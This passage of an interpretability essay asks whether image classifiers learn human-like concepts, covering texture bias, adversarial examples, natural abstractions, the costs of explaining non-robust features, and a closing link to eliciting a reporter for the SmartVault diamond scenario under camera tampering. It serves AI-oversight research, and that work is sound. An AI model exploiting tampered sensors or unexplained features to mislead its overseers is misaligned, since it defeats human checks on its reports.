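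Texture bias and adversarial examples both look like counter-evidence. The post's answer relies on a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable, which it attributes to Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and form confused versions instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer, and past that point they may become foreign again. Many readers learned of Olah's views on AI safety second-hand, from Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warns that everything in it is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

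The post places the image classifiers of the late 2010s in a "valley of confused abstractions" between simple models and human-level ones. It attributes their texture bias to the networks' design and to training on still photographs. An early human who analysed a tiger's fur instead of reacting to the large orange shape would not have survived, but a network trained on photographs faces no such pressure. The post attributes adversarial examples to the training data, which lead the network to separate classes along directions that mean little to people. More data of the same kind would not completely solve this, because many human concepts never appear in the data. Like Ilyas and colleagues, the post therefore concludes that training has to include human assumptions explicitly.

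The post also offers evidence in favour. Researchers found a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", which people also group together.

Wentworth agreed in the comments that convolution should favour repeating patterns such as texture, but argued that data matter far more than a learner's starting assumptions. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. He expects most of AI systems' unfamiliar concepts to be like this, usable by people, until models become so large that some of their concepts can't fit in a human brain. Another commenter compared such concepts to quantum mechanics, which would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible, to teach to someone from 200 years ago.

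### How the predictions have fared

Experiments by Hermann and colleagues, among others, traced texture bias mainly to training rather than to network design.

The post also predicted that networks trained on video would recognise shapes better than those trained on still images. Several models trained on stills have since reached shape-bias scores near or above the human level, so video isn't necessary for a high score, though it may still help. A fair test would train one network on video and an identical one on the same frames in random order. It would then compare how well they recognise overall form rather than their shape-bias scores, because blurring the test images is enough to raise those scores.

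The doubt about simply adding data looks justified so far. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with 2024 methods, matching human robustness by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

Linsley and colleagues' results resemble the last part of Olah's curve, since the most accurate networks matched monkey neurons less well than moderately accurate ones. But the decline began well before networks overtook people, whereas in Olah's curve it comes afterward. Changing the training objective also reversed the decline, so the objective seems to explain it better than the networks' growing ability does. Olah's curve also describes how easily people can interpret a model, which is not quite the same as the model's similarity to neurons.

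The evidence on convergence is mixed. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes finding the same features, connected in the same way, in different vision networks. Researchers have also found some of the simpler ones in humans. But one network usually can't recognize another's late-stage metamers, so networks that share basic features may still use them differently.

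Other researchers compare whole networks instead of single features. A group at MIT suggested that AI systems' internal representations become more alike as the systems become more capable. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes a re-examination, prompted by doubts about what the similarity scores meant, that found a more complex picture. A high score would be only a start for translation, because two systems can be similar overall and still differ on the feature that decides a particular case.

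### Convergence under shared conditions

A more modest explanation is that learners agree because their circumstances are alike. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast. Their shape also depended on having a backbone, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look quite different.

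The essay's main example is an image classifier by Fort and others that receives each picture at several resolutions at once and has to classify it consistently across them. Attacks on this classifier changed pictures in ways that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. Photographs from the internet were evidently enough for a network to learn something close to our concept of a mountain, but only with the right constraint on its design.

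If concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense, a translation that works on ordinary photographs should still work when the network's design or training changes. If concepts converge only under shared conditions, the network's concept of "apple" may match ours on every photograph anyone takes but differ once someone searches for the most apple-like image possible. The SmartVault system runs this kind of search when it looks for the plan that produces the best-looking predicted video.

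One commenter on the essay doubted that the two hypotheses differ much, because nearly all learners would face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. Another pointed out that colours that cluster tightly when described by their red, green and blue content can be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness, so a natural category would require a natural way of measuring similarity. A defender of natural abstractions answered that one can identify a concept using information theory without choosing such a measure. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues raises the same issue because it uses two measures of distance.

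Other critics think convergence depends almost entirely on similarities between the learners. Suppose two programs with little memory play a game on the same grid of black and white squares. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making the middle black and the rim white. The first needs a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "middle". An image classifier's input and task also differ from a person's. It receives only still images, with every pixel at full precision, and if it is trained on ImageNet, it has to tell about 120 breeds of dog apart.

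Defenders reply that a narrow learner will use only part of the natural set, while a very capable one will need nearly all of it. On this view, the results on texture and adversarial examples are a poor test of the hypothesis, because a narrow classifier could have unusual concepts whether the hypothesis is true or false.

### Four options and what they cost

Suppose someone needs to know the evidence for a label, and part of that evidence is a fragile, unfamiliar feature. The developer could restrict the model to robust features, magnify the feature until people can see it, teach people the new concept, or leave the feature unexplained and report only the conclusion with a figure for its reliability. The two-feature example gives a rough estimate of each option's drawbacks.

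| What the decision uses | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy when an attacker shifts $x_2$ by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both features, after adversarial training | about 88% | about 79% |
| $x_2$ alone, magnified for a person | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both features, weighted for the highest ordinary accuracy | 98.7% | about 9% |

In the example, restricting the model to $x_1$ lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%, about twelve times as many errors. Real classifiers have lost less accuracy on average, about eight percentage points in Bunzel's comparison. But the most robust model in the CIFAR-10 ranking made about thirteen times as many errors on ordinary images as the best ordinary classifier, which is close to the example's ratio. On tissue slides, errors roughly doubled. The benefit of the restriction is that users can recognise the features more often, though not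 always.

Magnifying the feature $x_2$ by a factor of 20 would make its class averages 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1. If faintness were the only obstacle, a person could then read it as accurately as a network. But magnification would also enlarge the attacker's shift from 0.2 to 4, so the altered image would look to the person like a good example of the wrong class. Magnification also can't simplify a feature. If Goh is right that many useful non-robust features are large collections of weak clues, magnifying them all would produce a vivid picture that is still hard to read. Exaggerating one attribute at a time, as Lang and colleagues did, might help, but mainly with standardised images.

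**Teaching the concept.** People learned part of the retinal sex cue in about 15 minutes. A ResNet-50 combines 2,048 features into its label, so teaching all of them at 15 minutes each would take 512 hours, or about thirteen working weeks. Superposition could make the real number of concepts larger, and if Li and colleagues are right, people would need a new course for a network trained by another method. In practice, teachers would choose the few features that matter most for an important decision. Unlike the other options, teaching lets people keep using the concept without the network.

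**Reporting only the conclusion.** This option costs no accuracy and no lessons, but the reliability figure applies only to images like those in the test. If an attacker has tampered with a fraction $q$ of the images, the accuracy of the original classifier is

$$98.7\% - 89.7\% \times q$$

The accuracy of using both features falls to 84.1%, the same as using $x_1$ alone, when $q$, the share of tampered images, is about 0.16. Using both is better below that level, even though nobody understands one of them, and using $x_1$ alone is better above it. But people who can't check the conclusions usually can't estimate $q$ either.

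A developer can also combine options by letting the network use both features and flagging images where they point to different classes. In the example, this would flag about 83% of tampered images and 17% of ordinary ones. A person would need to understand only $x_1$ to examine the flagged images, so $x_2$ wouldn't have to be translated. This is far from perfect, but it keeps most of the accuracy. It would fail against an attacker with a budget large enough to change both features.

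### Expensive or undefined

All of these options assume that a correct translation exists. Suppose two teams independently build translators for the same network, and both fit every case that people can check. If better tools and more data lead the teams to agree on new cases too, a correct translation was just hard to find. But if they know everything about the network and still have equally good reasons for different answers, the question has no determinate answer in the network's terms.

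It seems possible to translate the medical cues into terms people understand, but doing so would take a lot of work. Researchers have turned part of the retinal signal into measurements such as the number of vessel branches, and more work may explain more of it. The same is probably true of fine detail in ordinary photographs, because an instrument could make it visible, though nobody has yet shown that people could learn to use it.

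Some questions about what a vision model knows seem unanswerable but have a negative answer. If an adversarial example exploits a bug in one network, for instance, we can correctly say that the network had no evidence for its label. Similarly, if one stage of a network can't distinguish a bird from its metamer, we can correctly say that this stage doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

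Other questions have no definite answer because our own terms are imprecise. Two translators could agree on what the network does when someone smooths the wrinkles in an image of an elephant's skin, yet disagree about whether those wrinkles count as texture or local shape.

The question of how much each feature contributed to a score can also lack an answer. A network might give "cat" 10 points if it detects both a face and a pointed ear, and none if either is missing. Covering the face or the ear then removes all 10 points, yet neither earns any points alone. Dividing the credit equally would be a convention rather than a discovery about the network. This problem doesn't arise between the patches of a BagNet, which scores each one separately, but deeper networks are more likely to have it.

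Sometimes the problem is the image itself, because it doesn't depict a real object. Buckner discusses a photograph of a dress that divided people online because it looked blue under one assumption about the lighting and gold under another. Someone could settle the question by looking at the real dress, but an artificially generated version has no correct colour because there is no dress to examine. Buckner makes the same point about adversarial images. Most are artificial, such as a pattern of television static that a network labels as an animal, so there is no truth about what they "really" depict. The altered panda is an exception because it started as a photograph of an actual panda.

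### Image classifiers as a guide to other predictors

There is good reason to expect the same difficulties in other predictors, since developers train many of them in the same way as classifiers, with nothing to favour features that people recognise. Classifiers might even be an easy case, because people choose every label, the pictures show familiar things, and researchers can compare the network with human vision in detail. If classifiers still learn unfamiliar features, a model that learns to predict raw sensor readings without human categories to guide it could learn even less familiar ones.

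Buckner gives protein folding as a possible example. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape a protein folds into, beat the best existing methods on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Other work suggests that such predictions may depend on complex patterns of interaction spread along the whole molecule. Buckner speculates that these patterns resemble non-robust features because they are predictive, spread out and hard for people to understand. People have no everyday concepts for protein folding, so a network may have few human concepts to converge on.

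The argument against expecting a non-human ontology depends on the model's task. A classifier only has to give one label to a still image, so a BagNet can do well even though it would treat five unconnected wheels as strong evidence for "bike". A model that has to predict the next ten seconds of video can't rely on this shortcut, because five loose wheels and a bicycle move differently. Representing whole objects helps it predict motion with less computation. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that describing an apple atom by atom takes some $10^{25}$ quantities, while a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. It predicts that concepts of bodies in space will be among the most widely shared, and the location of a diamond is a concept of this kind.

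This objection applies more strongly to a model's conclusions than to the evidence it uses to reach them. A video model may well represent where the diamond is and still base much of its prediction on small cues that nobody would recognise. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues studied likewise represented shape but usually classified images by texture. A reporter asked about the diamond would need only the model's representation of its location, whatever else the model used. That representation would also have to stay accurate when someone tampers with the camera, which experiments on still photographs can't test.
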